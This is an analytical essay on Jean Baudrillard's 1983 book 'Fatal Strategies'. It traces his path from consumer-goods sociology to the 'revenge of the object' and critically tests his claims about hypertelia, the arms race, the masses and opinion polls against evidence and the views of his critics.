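# Jean Baudrillard's Fatal Strategies and the revenge of the object over the subject

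## From consumer goods to the 1983 book

*Les Stratégies fatales* (*Fatal Strategies*) is a 1983 book by Jean Baudrillard (1929–2007), a French sociologist and philosopher who wrote about consumer goods, the media and technology. In it, he argues that people no longer control the things they have made, and that things, events and crowds now get the better of anyone who claims to understand and manage them. He calls this the revenge of the object, or of "the crystal".

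Modern philosophy pairs the object with the subject, which is the human being, or humanity at large, as the one who knows, wants, plans and controls. The object is whatever the subject takes itself to know or control, such as a stone, a power grid, an election or a crowd. In the usual story, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Baudrillard*, the subject learns what reality is like, establishes firm grounds for that knowledge and then uses it to control the object. The best-known test of this story came in the seventeenth century, when René Descartes imagined an evil genius deceiving him about everything and found that he could still be sure of his own thinking. Control here depends on representation, since a person can steer a thing because they have a true account of it. Vanden Berg (2015) sees Baudrillard and the German philosopher Theodor Adorno as breaking with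 most of Western philosophy, which had put the subject first.

Baudrillard came to this quarrel from outside the profession. His grandparents were peasants and his parents civil servants. He told Gane (1993), in *Baudrillard Live*, that he was the first of the family to study, and that breaking with his parents set the pattern for his later breaks. He failed the *agrégation*, the competitive examination for French teachers, taught German in a lycée and translated Peter Weiss and Bertolt Brecht. He was thirty-seven when he became an assistant in sociology in 1966 at Nanterre, the university near Paris where the student revolt of 1968 began. According to the introduction to his late book *The Intelligence of Evil or the Lucidity Pact*, he taught there almost entirely from four books. Two of them, Marcel Mauss's *Essay on the Gift* and Georges Bataille's *The Accursed Share*, clearly influenced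 what he wrote next.

### From objects to "the Object"

The objects in *The System of Objects* (1968) are things found in shops and living rooms. In that book and the two that followed, Baudrillard claimed that consumer goods work like a language. A word gets its meaning from its differences from other words, and a sports car gets its prestige from its differences from other cars, which advertisers point out. He called this prestige sign-value and added it to the two values Marx had given the commodity, its usefulness and its price. The subject already has less control here than it supposes. Buyers feel free, as Poster (2013) explains in introducing a selection of Baudrillard's writings, while the system of goods sorts people into groups.

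Baudrillard broke with Marxism in *The Mirror of Production* (1973). Marx had attacked exchange value, what a thing can be traded for, but treated use value, what it is good for, as the genuine part of the commodity. Baudrillard replied that need and usefulness also belong to the capitalist way of seeing things, so Marxists who define human beings as producers repeat the view they want to overthrow. His alternative, which he called symbolic exchange, drew on Mauss's account of societies where every gift calls for a return and on Bataille's idea that waste and expenditure are more basic to human life than saving. Poster finds some nostalgia in this, and Baudrillard later dropped the term as too confusing. He kept the idea that a relation of power can reverse, which he called reversibility.

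Simulation, the idea that made Baudrillard famous, took shape between *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976) and *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981). It means the production of reality from models and signs that no longer copy an original. *Simulacra and Simulation* starts from a fable by Jorge Luis Borges in which imperial cartographers draw a map so detailed that it covers the territory exactly. Baudrillard thinks the fable is dated because it still assumes a territory that existed before the map, whereas in simulation the map comes first. Poster's example is the television newscast that creates the news to have something to narrate. Simulation differs from lying in that it leaves no separate truth to compare it with.

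If that is right, the philosophers' subject may lose its control over things, since that control depended on representing them truly. But Baudrillard's evidence is narrow. Poster objects that he writes about television images as if nothing else in society mattered, and that he ignores counterexamples such as the Vietnam War, when the new media informed the public with pictures that referred to real events.

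*Seduction* (1979) supplied the other half of the later argument. Baudrillard contrasted seduction with production. He used the word to mean a game of appearances with its own rules, in which whatever attracts has a hold over whoever desires it, so the object's position starts to look stronger than the subject's. Feminist readers took him to be telling women to go back to relying on their charms. He replied in a 1983 interview, which Gane reprints, that he had meant a subversive power, a mastery of the game that does not show up in ordinary relations of power. This only partly answers the complaint because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, seduction in his sense leaves existing institutions unchanged.

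By 1983 Baudrillard saw the object as an adversary. In *Revenge of the Crystal*, an interview from a visit to Montreal shortly after the book came out, he told Bellavance that his relation to the object had "completely changed" and only the word was the same. He had begun with an obsession with objects, used them as a roundabout way of getting at the relation between subject and object, and ended up, he said with a laugh, in "the Object". His image for it is the crystal, a pure object or pure event with no precise origin or end, though the subject keeps trying to give it both. It has no desires and no picture of itself, yet he credits it with passions, including ruse, irony and indifference.

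By this point, "object" also covers the masses, nuclear weapons and works of art. In the closing chapter of Fatal Strategies, Baudrillard says that it also means "all of us" and our social and political order. The encyclopedia presents his whole career as continuous, with the growing power of things over people as its theme from the start. That seems half right. The early books do argue that goods shape what people want, but they offer nothing to show that things deflect people's purposes, so a reader can accept their argument without accepting his later claim about the object's revenge.

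### Why he gave up critique

Until the mid-1970s Baudrillard wrote as a critic, describing a bad state of affairs from the standpoint of a better one. He stopped because he came to think that opposition strengthens what it opposes. In *Things Surpass Themselves*, an interview from the mid-1980s, he told Rötzer (1995) that every critique "only feeds the system", and that he and others had learned this in practice as well as in theory.

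Part of the reasoning is that critics have to argue in terms their opponents supply, as Marx did with use value, and so they preserve those terms. Baudrillard similarly told Bellavance that *Seduction* moves away from psychoanalysis without attacking it directly, because a critique reinforces its target.

Baudrillard's practical experience came from two journals he worked on. At *Utopie*, a small radical review of the 1960s, the contributors knew who the enemy was and believed a movement was listening. By 1975 or 1976, under the liberal presidency of Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, he felt that contributors to such journals had nothing important left to say. The later journal, *Traverses*, operated inside the Pompidou Centre in Paris and partly against it. When the Socialists came to power, they used the centre to press the journal to become a "social" review that answered to the public. He concluded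 that the new society had absorbed its own margins and left no subversive position to take.

This is weak support for a claim about every critique, and Baudrillard himself supplied a counterexample. Talking to Rötzer about the Greenpeace affair of 1985, in which French agents sank one of the environmental group's ships, he complained that the French media had failed to play the part the press played in Watergate, which ended an American presidency. He would presumably answer that times had changed, since he also said that such a scandal would once have brought down a government immediately. His claim would then concern only one period, and evidence could settle it, but he never tried to collect any.

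Rötzer raised a harder problem, that someone who looks for a standpoint the system cannot absorb still wants what a critic wants. Baudrillard more or less agreed. He said that anyone who uses language stays critical to some degree, and that he could not tell whether he had got beyond his "critical shadow". He said he had tried to leave the subject's side, with all its plans, and speak from the object's, though he granted that this might be impossible. An essay in the magazine herri reports his critics' verdict that he undermines his own position along with his opponents', but its writer still finds it hard to resist the impression that he brings alarming features of modern life to light.

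### The book

Grasset published *Les Stratégies fatales* in Paris in 1983. Semiotext(e) published the English translation, *Fatal Strategies*, by Phil Beitchman and W. G. J. Niesluchowski, in 1990. Jacques Mourrain, who translated the opening and closing chapters for Poster's selection, warns that American readers take "fatal" to mean "deadly", while the French *fatal* primarily means destined or inevitable, and only secondarily disastrous. He was tempted to translate the title as "Fateful Strategies".

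Baudrillard's *Fatal Strategies* (1999), the second edition from Pluto Press, lists five chapters. "Ecstasy and Inertia" is written in short bursts of prose, many of which follow the pattern "more true than the true". Baudrillard uses "ecstasy" for a quality that becomes so extreme it loses its meaning. He also introduces hypertelia, the growth of a thing beyond its purpose, wonders what would happen if light slowed to human speeds, and walks through the ruins of Pompeii.

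"Figures of the Transpolitical" describes a series of types: the obese, the hostage and the obscene. "Transpolitical" is Baudrillard's term for a condition in which fields such as politics, sex and art spread beyond their old boundaries. "Ironic Strategies" has three parts, on the evil genie of the social, of the object and of passion. The genie is a version of Descartes's deceiver, which Descartes had reasoned his way past. In Baudrillard's version, according to the encyclopedia, the object itself is the evil genie, and the subject does not win.

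"The Object and Its Destiny" has seven sections, the most of the five chapters. They begin with "Supremacy", move through the absolute commodity (Charles Baudelaire's idea of the work of art), the sexual object and the crystal's revenge, and end with the "ceremony of the world". Baudrillard opens the last chapter, "For a Principle of Evil", by asking whether fatal strategies exist at all, and admits that he does not seem to have described them, or even touched on them. He told Rötzer that the "evil" in the title is a metaphor for the way things twist, and that anyone who takes it seriously as a principle is talking nonsense.

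Readers who want an argument with premises will find Baudrillard's manner exasperating. Poster calls it hyperbolic and declarative, and says that Baudrillard often omits sustained analysis where it is needed and refuses to limit his claims. The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont attacked his use of scientific terms as metaphors, and the pages on slow light are easy to criticize on this ground. Those pages contain no physics, and in them Baudrillard asks the reader to picture a world in which the image of a thing outlasts the thing, as he believes happens with public events.

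### How he wanted it read

His defence is that he never offered the book as findings. He told Rötzer that simulation, seduction and fatal strategies are "hypotheses and metaphors", not concepts. To Bellavance he described theory as a kind of narrative, full of small stories and digressions, and when the interviewer asked whether theory then has the right not to be true, he said "Absolutely". He still refused to call his work literature. He wanted a serious theory that would challenge reality instead of reflecting it, and that would do what it talks about. He said that when he writes about simulation, his discourse simulates.

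This way of working descends from pataphysics, a mock discipline invented by Alfred Jarry, the French playwright who wrote *Ubu Roi*. Jarry defined it as "the science of imaginary solutions", which studies the laws that govern exceptions and describes a universe supplementary to the familiar one. A pataphysician makes up a rule that nobody believes and seriously works out its consequences, to see how the ordinary world looks from there. Baudrillard met Jarry's work as a schoolboy and later described himself as a "pataphysician at twenty". In the first chapter of *Fatal Strategies* he announces a "pataphysics of systems". His imaginary solution is to suppose that the object is cleverer than the subject. He calls a theory fatal if it starts from this supposition, and banal if it starts from the usual one, that the subject is cleverer.

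The encyclopedia criticizes him for wanting some readers to take him as a guide to what is really happening and others to enjoy the joke. The criticism is fair, but some of the book's claims can still be checked against evidence because they are plain predictions, however ironically he meant them. In the last chapter, he says flatly that nuclear war will not take place because it would leave no one to watch, and people value the spectacle above their own survival. No such war has happened, but believers in the balance of terror, whose explanation he rejects, expected the same thing, so the outcome does not favour his explanation over theirs.

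The general hypothesis is harder to test. Baudrillard asks us to suppose, for once, "a fatal and enigmatic bias in the order of things", and he told Rötzer that nobody can yet verify what comes from the object. A reader can still apply the hypothesis by assuming that a given system will defeat its managers' intentions and checking whether this identifies failures that the managers' own account missed. But Baudrillard also counts successes as support. He writes that when things obey, their obedience secretly contains a disobedience, so no outcome could count against the hypothesis. His argument about growth is easier to test because he names particular systems and says what they have outgrown.

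## Hypertelia: how systems grow past their purposes

Baudrillard makes his argument about growth in "Ecstasy and Inertia", the opening chapter of *Fatal Strategies*. He starts by rejecting the dialectic, the pattern Hegel and Marx saw in history, in which opposed forces struggle until something new reconciles them. He writes that the universe "moves toward the extremes, and not toward equilibrium" (trans. Jacques Mourrain, 1988). In his view, nothing corrects a tendency that has gone too far, so it goes further.

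### From ecstasy to the dead point

People ordinarily judge a quality against its opposite, as when they call one coat beautiful compared with an ugly one. Baudrillard asks what happens when a quality no longer has an opposite and can only outdo itself, and he calls the result ecstasy. Fashion is his clearest case. Designers replace last year's coat even though nobody has shown it is ugly, and the new coat only has to go further than the old one. He thinks fashion fascinates people whether or not they find it beautiful. Simulation takes the real to this same extreme, and pornography does so with sex. He says sex disappears more effectively in pornography than it ever did under repression and morality.

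He also says that fashion has "absorbed all the energy of the ugly". He does not explain what this energy is, but he seems to mean that designers can now use ugly things as material, so ugliness no longer counts against a design. His example from art is Marcel Duchamp, who exhibited a wine rack in a gallery. Once a wine rack can be art, artists can no longer measure art against ordinary objects.

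Baudrillard thinks that chance and indeterminacy have entered modern life and left people unsure of their purposes. In his account, they respond with "an excess of causality and teleology" (teleology is explanation by purpose) rather than by caring less about purpose. Officials who no longer agree on what schools are for, to take an example he does not use, may set more targets and tests. He calls the outcome hypertelic, or "more functional than the functional". The same doubt leads people to explain too much. Psychoanalysts trace the whole mind back to infancy, and historians document everything, until their references feed on one another. In *Things Surpass Themselves*, he told Rötzer that things become meaningless in this way because they have too much meaning, not because they have lost it.

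At some stage the system passes what Baudrillard calls the "dead point", using the English phrase even in the French text. After it, nobody can reverse the system, contradict it or reconsider its purpose. He takes the idea from a note by the writer Elias Canetti, who was tormented by the thought that humanity had left reality at a certain moment without noticing, and who wanted to find that moment. Baudrillard thinks the search is hopeless, because anyone who could find the point could also go back through it, and he grants that it may never have existed. The idea is therefore hard to apply, since people inside a system could not tell whether it had passed its dead point or was just very hard to reverse.

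Inertia follows, which is best understood here in the physicist's sense that a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it. The system goes on growing, and nobody can steer it. Baudrillard includes the masses, which he calls the ecstasy of the social, in this "inertia by acceleration". Events still happen, but they have no consequences, and people can assign any cause to them with equal confidence.

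His examples from nature and history are brief. The cancer cell shows "hypervitality in a single direction" because it keeps dividing when the body has no use for more cells. The crustacean wanders so far from the ocean that it cannot get back, but nothing has grown, so it illustrates only the point of no return. He says of the Easter Island statues only that they became more and more gigantic.

The statues may have a different explanation from Baudrillard's: if rival groups carved them to outdo one another, each larger statue served a purpose for its makers, even though the contest as a whole had none. This explanation doesn't require the carvers to have been uncertain about their purpose, and such uncertainty plays no part in the growth of cancer cells either. The examples fit his description of growth past use fairly well, but they give little support to his claim that uncertainty causes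 it.

### The word before Baudrillard

Hypertelia began as a biological term for features that develop beyond any use to the animal. Baudrillard has this sense in mind when he denies that hypertelic growth is just "an accident in the evolution of certain species".

Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), a French philosopher of technology, applied the word to machines so specialized that a small change in their conditions makes them useless. In *Culture and technics*, Simondon (1965) also applies it to farming, writing that breeders push animals onto "hypertelic paths, paths that lead nowhere for the species". His examples include the fattened bull, the dairy cow and the grafted plant with enormous fruit. These traits still benefit the farmer, who can sell the cow's extra milk even though it doesn't help the cow. Baudrillard, by contrast, thinks hypertelic systems no longer serve any outside purpose.

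Simondon's *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958) also shows how a machine can accumulate parts without getting much better. One example is the Coolidge tube, which produces X-rays by firing electrons at a metal target. Most of the energy turns into heat, which limits how strong and how narrow the beam can be. Engineers made the target rotate, which spread the heat and allowed more power. But if the rotation stopped, the metal would melt almost at once, so they added a relay that cut the power whenever the motor had no current. The relay could fail too, because a worn axle might keep the target from turning while the motor still had current. Simondon concludes that such minor improvements "obstruct major improvements" because they hide the real fault, the tube's waste of most of its energy, and give people a false sense of steady progress.

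This is close to hypertelia as Baudrillard understands it, except that Baudrillard describes saturation and leaves out the invention that can resolve it. Bontems (2009) explains in *Gilbert Simondon's Genetic "Mecanology" and the understanding of laws of technical evolution* that Simondon thought periods of gradual adaptation end in saturation, and that an inventor then has to reorganize the whole device. Simondon was greatly impressed by a turbine in which the French engineer Jean Guimbal put the generator in oil inside the water pipe, so that a stronger flow, which produces more heat, also carries more heat away.

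Baudrillard probably took the word from Simondon, whose 1958 book he had quoted in the introduction to *The System of Objects*. But he could also have found it in biology, and the notes to the translated chapters do not mention Simondon, though they cite Canetti and Paul Virilio, a French theorist of speed and war.

### Exxon's twelve volumes

Baudrillard uses the oil company Exxon as an example of an overgrown information system. The American government, he writes, asked for a complete report on the company's activities around the world and got twelve volumes of 1,000 pages each. Reading them, let alone analyzing them, would take more than a few years' work. "Where is the information?" he asks. He gives no date or source for the story.

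The arithmetic does not support him. A reader who manages 50 pages a working day would finish 12,000 pages in 240 days, about one working year. Taking three years would mean reading only about 17 pages a day. Six officials splitting the volumes and reading 50 pages a day each would finish in 40 days.

The point still partly holds. A year is too long if the government has to decide something this month, and officials who split the reading would each know a sixth of the company and have to trust colleagues for the rest. The government presumably wanted to understand what Exxon was doing, and asking for a complete account made that harder. In the mid-1980s, Baudrillard similarly told Rötzer that computers would let people condense everything and have it all in front of them without giving them more power to interpret it.

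But this example falls well short of a dead point. The government could have asked for a fifty-page summary, and an investigator looking for one payment or one subsidiary would want the full record. Baudrillard also overlooks a more ordinary explanation, which is that a company with something to hide can bury it by handing over everything. If Exxon's lawyers did that, the twelve volumes served Exxon's purpose very well, though not the government's.

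Baudrillard jokes that societies may need an "information dietetics", with institutions whose job is to uninform people. He is more serious about systems of prevention, which he thinks can cause the harm they exist to prevent. He reports that experts had calculated that if a government declared an emergency in response to an earthquake prediction, the panic would do more damage than the earthquake. He concludes that a state able to predict earthquakes and prevent their effects would be more dangerous than the earthquakes.

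The calculation may well be right for a particular city and an unreliable forecast. It doesn't apply to prevention in general, since a building code saves lives without anyone announcing an emergency. Baudrillard's own next example is evidence against the general claim, because it concerns people who suffered from too little protection. Earthquake survivors in southern Italy were furious with their government because it had neglected them and the media had arrived before the rescuers. He says their anger was justified, and can only add that they would have hated a perfect system more.

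### The arms race as a test

Of his examples, Baudrillard makes the most definite claims about nuclear weapons. He says that the stockpiling of strategic weapons follows the same logic as the growth of the world's population. With both, in his view, the species has crossed a point after which it is impossible "to turn back, to decelerate, or to slow down".

He sees an advantage in this. Once the arsenals can destroy everything, no war aim is in proportion to them and war has nowhere to take place, so he writes that "we must hope that nuclear escalation and the arms race will persist". He fears de-escalation because, if the powers cut their arsenals back to a usable size, they would create a confined space for fighting, and the weapons would become useful again.

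This argument makes some sense. Two states that can annihilate each other cannot win much by doing it, whereas a small weapon with a limited target might tempt a general. Defenders of deterrence have long used similar reasoning against deep cuts. But the argument doesn't fit with the dead point, because if nobody can slow the arms race down, there is no need to hope that it will continue.

Within a few years governments did slow the nuclear arms race. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and in 1991 they signed a treaty to reduce their long-range forces. The world's stockpile fell from roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to fewer than 13,000 in the 2020s. Population growth is also a poor example. The world's population is still rising, but its growth rate peaked in the 1960s, well before Baudrillard wrote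 that growth could not slow down.

A defender could reply that the remaining warheads still far exceed any military purpose. That is a reasonable defence of hypertelia, but it abandons the idea of the dead point, because governments can evidently shrink an arsenal even when it is excessive. The simpler explanation from Easter Island also works better here. Each superpower built weapons because it was unsure what the other had and intended, and once inspectors and treaties reduced that uncertainty, both could stop without undue risk.

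Baudrillard's fear about disarmament is harder to judge. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the cuts began, which counts a little against him. But the cuts left enough warheads to destroy both sides many times over, so nobody has tried the small, usable arsenals he feared. And if people's attachment to the spectacle prevents nuclear war, as he argues in his last chapter, it is unclear why smaller arsenals should be more dangerous.

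Baudrillard could hardly cite the Gulf War of 1991 as the return of war that he had predicted, although it could have helped his case. It broke out while the superpowers were disarming, and it was fought in a limited area with conventional weapons. But a few days before it began, he had published an essay titled "The Gulf war will not take place". Afterwards, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he maintained that it had not taken place, because it was a media spectacle and not a genuine war.

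### Kellner on frozen history

Douglas Kellner, the American philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks such mistakes come from Baudrillard's method. Baudrillard describes history as the expansion of a technological order that becomes irrational through its own excesses. Kellner objects that this account is too abstract and hides how people build particular technologies and why those technologies go wrong. He thinks it also hides the crises of global capitalism, ethnic conflict and the rise of fundamentalism.

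The objection is strong. In his example of the X-ray tube, Simondon explains which part overheats, what the engineers added and what a real solution would have to do. Baudrillard leaves out this kind of detail and finds the same logic in tumours, company reports and missiles, so a reader cannot work out from his account why missile numbers fell. He might answer that he was offering metaphors. A metaphor can be useful without such detail, but a claim that nobody can slow the arms race needs some account of the people who might try.

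Kellner's other example is the Berlin Wall. In his 1989 essay "Anorexic Ruins", Baudrillard treated the wall as a sign that history had frozen and nothing more could happen between communism and capitalism. The wall came down that November. The failed forecast is a problem for the theory because it follows from the theory. If deterrence had carried both blocs past the dead point, neither should have been able to change.

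Baudrillard answered in *The Illusion of the End* (1992) that the upheavals of 1989 to 1991 were "weak events" and that events were still on strike. He argued that communism had collapsed from its own inertia, not because it had lost a war or a battle of ideas. The former communist states had then joined the world market, which left the West without an opponent or an alternative.

He has a point about the manner of the collapse, which surprised people partly because it involved so little fighting. But his reply replaced the essay's claim that nothing more could happen with the claim that what had happened was too weak to count, and he offered no measure of an event's strength apart from his own verdict. By 1992 he was also using inertia to explain why a system fell apart, though in 1983 he had used it to explain why nobody could alter one.

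Baudrillard himself later declared the strike over. In *Le Monde* in November 2001, he called the attacks of September 11 a "strong event", "the mother of all events", and so accepted that history could start again. In the 1983 chapter, he had mocked people who hoped for this, comparing them to a stray satellite trying to re-enter the atmosphere.

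## How the object defeats the subject

In Baudrillard's argument about hypertelia, a system can outgrow its purpose without anyone opposing it. The later chapters of *Fatal Strategies* add an adversary, the object. His distinction between banal and fatal theories also applies to ways of acting. A pollster with a banal strategy is sure of being cleverer than the object, so they blame strange answers on poor technique and reword the question or correct the sample, while a pollster with a fatal strategy suspects that the answers are the object's way of escaping the poll.

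Baudrillard describes the defeat as a kind of overbidding. People impose rules on a thing, and it follows them further than anyone wanted, until the rules work against their purpose. The subject then "succumbs to the transgression of his own objectives". Railway workers do something similar when they work to rule and stop the trains by observing every regulation. But the workers usually want something, such as higher pay, and Baudrillard thinks the object is stronger because it wants nothing.

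### An adversary without desires

Baudrillard told Bellavance that the object is "without imaginary" and that this is its sovereignty. The imaginary, a term from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, covers the images through which people see themselves, beginning with the infant who recognizes itself in a mirror. A self-image and the desires that go with it give a person weak points. Managers can offer strikers money if they know the strikers want it, and a psychoanalyst can interpret a patient's dreams as wishes. An object has no wishes to discover and no vanity to flatter, so nobody can decode it or bargain with it. He allowed only two possibilities, desire and destiny, and put the object on the side of destiny.

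The revenge of the crystal is that the object becomes more of an object than the subject had planned. The subject gave things the role of object, expecting them to stay available for study and use. In the account Baudrillard gave Bellavance, the thing takes this role to its limit, becomes purely an object, and so escapes every system of interpretation. In the last chapter of Fatal Strategies, he illustrates this with the Greek myth in which the Sphinx asked Oedipus a riddle whose answer was "man", and Oedipus solved it. Now, Baudrillard writes, people question the Sphinx, and it does not answer.

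This explains why nobody can negotiate with an object, but it doesn't show that the object wins. A river in flood has no desires, and engineers still contain it because they can predict how high the water will rise. Baudrillard replies that the object lets people's equations work on conditions that nobody knows and that could suddenly change. The conditions could change, but in the eighteenth century David Hume made much the same point about all past regularities, and it gives no reason to expect the flood wall to fail.

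Poster offers a more modest defence. He says Baudrillard never denied that a person can plan a walk to the next block and arrive there, but doubted that the same kind of reasoning could make sense of the present age as a whole. If Poster is right, rivers and flood walls are irrelevant, and the argument depends on examples from society.

### Irony, reversal and evil

One small example is a news item that Baudrillard quotes in his 1985 essay "The Masses". It was meant to reassure metro passengers. According to the item, of every fifty people who take the metro twice a day for sixty years, only one is in danger of attack, and there is no reason why it should be you. Reading this could make a passenger think about being attacked for the first time. Baudrillard enjoys what he calls the "involuntary humor" of statistics.

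Objective irony is the same effect on a larger scale. Things depart from the purposes people set for them, and no one intends the irony. Baudrillard contrasted it with the subjective irony of the Romantics and Kierkegaard, in which a person stands back from the world and mocks it. He told Bellavance that the great age of subjective irony had perhaps ended.

Baudrillard applied reversibility, an idea he had kept from symbolic exchange, to every relation of control. He said that myths are full of reversals, while modern societies rely on processes that are supposed to run one way, such as production and progress. He insisted that reversibility is a rule of play and not a law, because people can break a law and he couldn't see how anyone could break this rule. But a rule that nobody can break is more like a law of nature than like the rules of chess. He also gave little reason to believe that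 reversibility always holds, and some forms of domination have lasted for centuries.

The "principle of evil" combines reversibility with permanent antagonism. Subject and object can change places, as duellists gain and lose the advantage, but they can never be reconciled. Something can be "evil" in this sense without harming anyone. Baudrillard compared this antagonism with Freud's view that the drive towards life will never absorb the drive towards death. The "good", by contrast, is the hope that opposites will be reconciled and that the world will come to mirror the people who study it.

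### The masses

Baudrillard's most developed example is the public that politicians, broadcasters and pollsters try to inform and lead. In "Requiem for the Media", an essay from the early 1970s, he had argued that the mass media dominate people because people cannot answer them. He relied on Mauss's account of gifts, in which a gift that the recipient cannot return gives the giver power over them. At that time he took the audience's silence as a sign of its defeat.

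*In the Shadow of the Silent Majorities* (1978) reverses this judgement and treats the silence as the answer. Baudrillard's example is a night in November 1977 when France extradited Klaus Croissant, a lawyer who had defended West German left-wing militants. A few hundred people protested outside the prison while some twenty million watched the French football team qualify for the World Cup. Critics blamed the authorities for distracting the public. Baudrillard found this contemptuous, since it assumed that people would have cared about the extradition if nobody had misled them. Gane calls the book a defence of the masses' right to stay out of reach of socialists, educators and others who want to improve them.

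In a 1983 interview that Gane reprints, Baudrillard said that "the masses" are an effect, not a population or a sum of individuals. The term doesn't refer to the poor or the uneducated. He later said that everyone belongs to the masses, because in each person the mass exists alongside the intelligent being who despises it.

The 1985 essay applies this to opinion polls. Pollsters assume that people will willingly tell the truth if asked properly. When respondents misunderstand, can't decide or say what the interviewer seems to want, pollsters treat this as an error to correct. Baudrillard suggests that such responses may be an attack, a "counterstrategy by the object". He also thinks the public follows the polls as a kind of betting game, and that only politicians and pollsters believe in them.

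Baudrillard has a better argument about uncertainty. Once newspapers publish polls, voters read them, and nobody can find out what the same voters would have thought otherwise. More polling cannot remove this uncertainty, because polling created it. The difficulty is real, but he goes too far in saying that we will never know whether a poll has influenced anyone. Researchers can show a poll to some people, chosen at random, and compare their answers with those of people who did not see it.

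The idea of a counterstrategy is weaker. If people who refuse to take part differ from people who agree, a poll will be wrong even if nobody is resisting it. Election polls also often come within a few points of the result, so if the masses are secretly resisting pollsters, they are having little effect.

Baudrillard's picture of the masses as masters is harder to dismiss. Beau Brummell, the English dandy, is said to have looked out over a landscape of lakes and asked his valet, "Which lake do I prefer?" Baudrillard thinks the public treats politicians, advertisers and experts as Brummell treated his valet. In his view, people find choosing tedious, so they leave it to these servants, who believe they are in charge.

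This is a fair description of how many people deal with pensions or party programmes. But Brummell could overrule or dismiss his valet, and little depended on which lake he preferred. Citizens who leave a decision about war to their government have given up something they may not get back. Baudrillard's explanation of the delegation also creates a difficulty for his theory. He says that people's "deepest desire" is perhaps to give someone else responsibility for their desires. If so, the masses do want something, and a politician who finds out what it is can use it.

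The public can also defeat those trying to improve it by doing too much of what they ask. Genosko (1994), in *Baudrillard and Signs*, explains this as a "counter-gift". The state gives the people culture, and they return the gift with interest by crowding into the Pompidou Centre in such numbers that their weight threatens the building. They do the same with consumer goods by consuming them to excess. Excessive compliance fits the theory of gifts more clearly than silence does, because in Mauss's account someone who returns nothing normally loses standing.

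The passage on holidays in *Fatal Strategies* takes the idea furthest. Baudrillard says that people can be more deeply bored on holiday than at home, although a holiday contains everything that should make them happy. He denies that this is a disappointment. In his view, they go away to find the monotony of everyday life in a stronger form, not an alternative to it. "I am not joking," he adds, and he calls the increase of boredom a kind of salvation. He explains voluntary servitude, in which people put up with rulers they could throw off, in the same way. He thinks they free themselves from a bad condition by intensifying it.

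The observation about boredom is sharp, but the explanation is hard to believe. People who are bored by the sea may have expected too much, and many holidaymakers are not bored. The obvious way to find out would be to ask them, but in the interview quoted above, Baudrillard called it naive to think that people tell the truth when asked about their sexual behaviour. If he is equally sceptical of what they say about their holidays, he cannot tell people who seek boredom from people who put up with it.

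### Three meanings of "fatal strategy"

Some of the confusion about the book comes from its title. Baudrillard uses "fatal strategy" for what objects do, for what people can do and for a way of writing theory, and his readers often switch between these meanings. Kellner, for example, first describes fatal strategies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as pushing a system's values to an extreme in the hope that the system will collapse or reverse, and later as submitting to the object.

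In an object's fatal strategy, a rule produces the opposite of what its makers intended. Nobody plans this, so "strategy" is a figure of speech. Baudrillard knows the phrase is awkward and asks how there can be fate if there is strategy. His answer, that fate is at the heart of every strategy, restates the puzzle more than it solves it.

A person who pushes a system to its extreme does have a plan. In the documentary *Super Size Me* (2004), Morgan Spurlock ate nothing but McDonald's for thirty days and accepted the largest portion whenever the staff offered it. He did only what the company invited its customers to do, and he gained about eleven kilograms. A few weeks after the first screening, McDonald's announced it would drop the "supersize" portions, though it denied the film was the reason. The method resembles the object's overbidding, but it worked on audiences because they thought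 health was better than illness. Spurlock is therefore a critic in the sense Baudrillard had given up, someone who judges a state of affairs by comparing it with a better one.

The third use concerns the writer. Baudrillard says in the last chapter that theory may be the only fatal strategy, and he repeated this to Patrice Bollon in an interview in Gane's collection. A theorist who adopts this strategy gives up trying to master the subject matter. Bollon found the book frustrating because its meaning seemed to evaporate just as he grasped it, and Baudrillard agreed that the book was like that. But a book can baffle its readers whether or not objects baffle the people who use them, so his style is no evidence for his claims about objects.

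### Whether the object is a subject in disguise

Bellavance objected that a cunning, ironic and vengeful object sounds like a "quasi-subject". Baudrillard replied that the object is not passive, but is not a subject either, because it has no imaginary and no desire. He told Bollon that he was describing "a sort of ruse", a laying of false trails, without trying to turn the object back into a subject.

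The reply does not quite work. A ruse is something one party does to mislead another, and revenge requires a grievance. If Baudrillard means these words literally, he has given the object a mind after all. If he means them as metaphors, he is claiming only that actions often have results nobody intended. That claim is true and important, but sociologists had studied it since at least 1936, when Robert Merton published a well-known essay about it. It is also no reason to think that unintended results will usually go against the people who acted.

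Baudrillard can avoid this choice only where the object consists of people, who can be cunning and hold grudges. He writes in the book that when he talks about the object and its fatal strategies, he is talking about human beings and their "inhuman strategies". This makes his account of the masses more plausible, but it also means the account cannot support his claims about things in general.

Trifonova argues in *Is There a Subject in Hyperreality?* that becoming an object is itself a human project, one more standpoint from which people look at themselves. Anyone who describes a pure object has to use human words, including "master", "power" and "inhuman". She also thinks Baudrillard's real worry is about the subject, which in his writing sacrifices itself to prove that something can still affect it.

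Her argument is convincing as an account of Baudrillard's motives. He did tell Bollon that he had put more of his own life into *Fatal Strategies* than into his earlier books. It is less decisive against the theory itself. A geologist also has human reasons for studying rocks and describes them in human words, but that doesn't make the geology about the geologist. Baudrillard's problem is that words he uses, such as "irony" and "revenge", describe relations between minds, and he has no others to replace them.

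Kellner adds an argument, which he credits to Adorno, that there can be no pure object without a subject and no subject without an object. The two terms define each other, as "buyer" and "seller" do, so nobody can abandon one for the other. This counts against a final victory of the object, because if the subject disappeared, the object would have nothing left to defeat. It doesn't count against the claim that things exist and elude people, since a mountain would still be there if nobody had ever looked at it. Baudrillard half accepted the argument. He told Bellavance that once subject and object prove reversible, the terms "disappear as such" and have to enter another relationship. He preferred a radical antagonism, which he calls the principle of evil. But an antagonism needs two sides, so the object could never win it for good.

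### Taking the object's side in politics

Kellner objects mainly to Baudrillard's politics. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he says that in the late 1970s Baudrillard still saw the masses' refusal as resistance, but later gave up the hope of emancipation and told people to surrender to objects. Kellner traces the problem to Baudrillard's early books, which have no account of people as agents who could change society.

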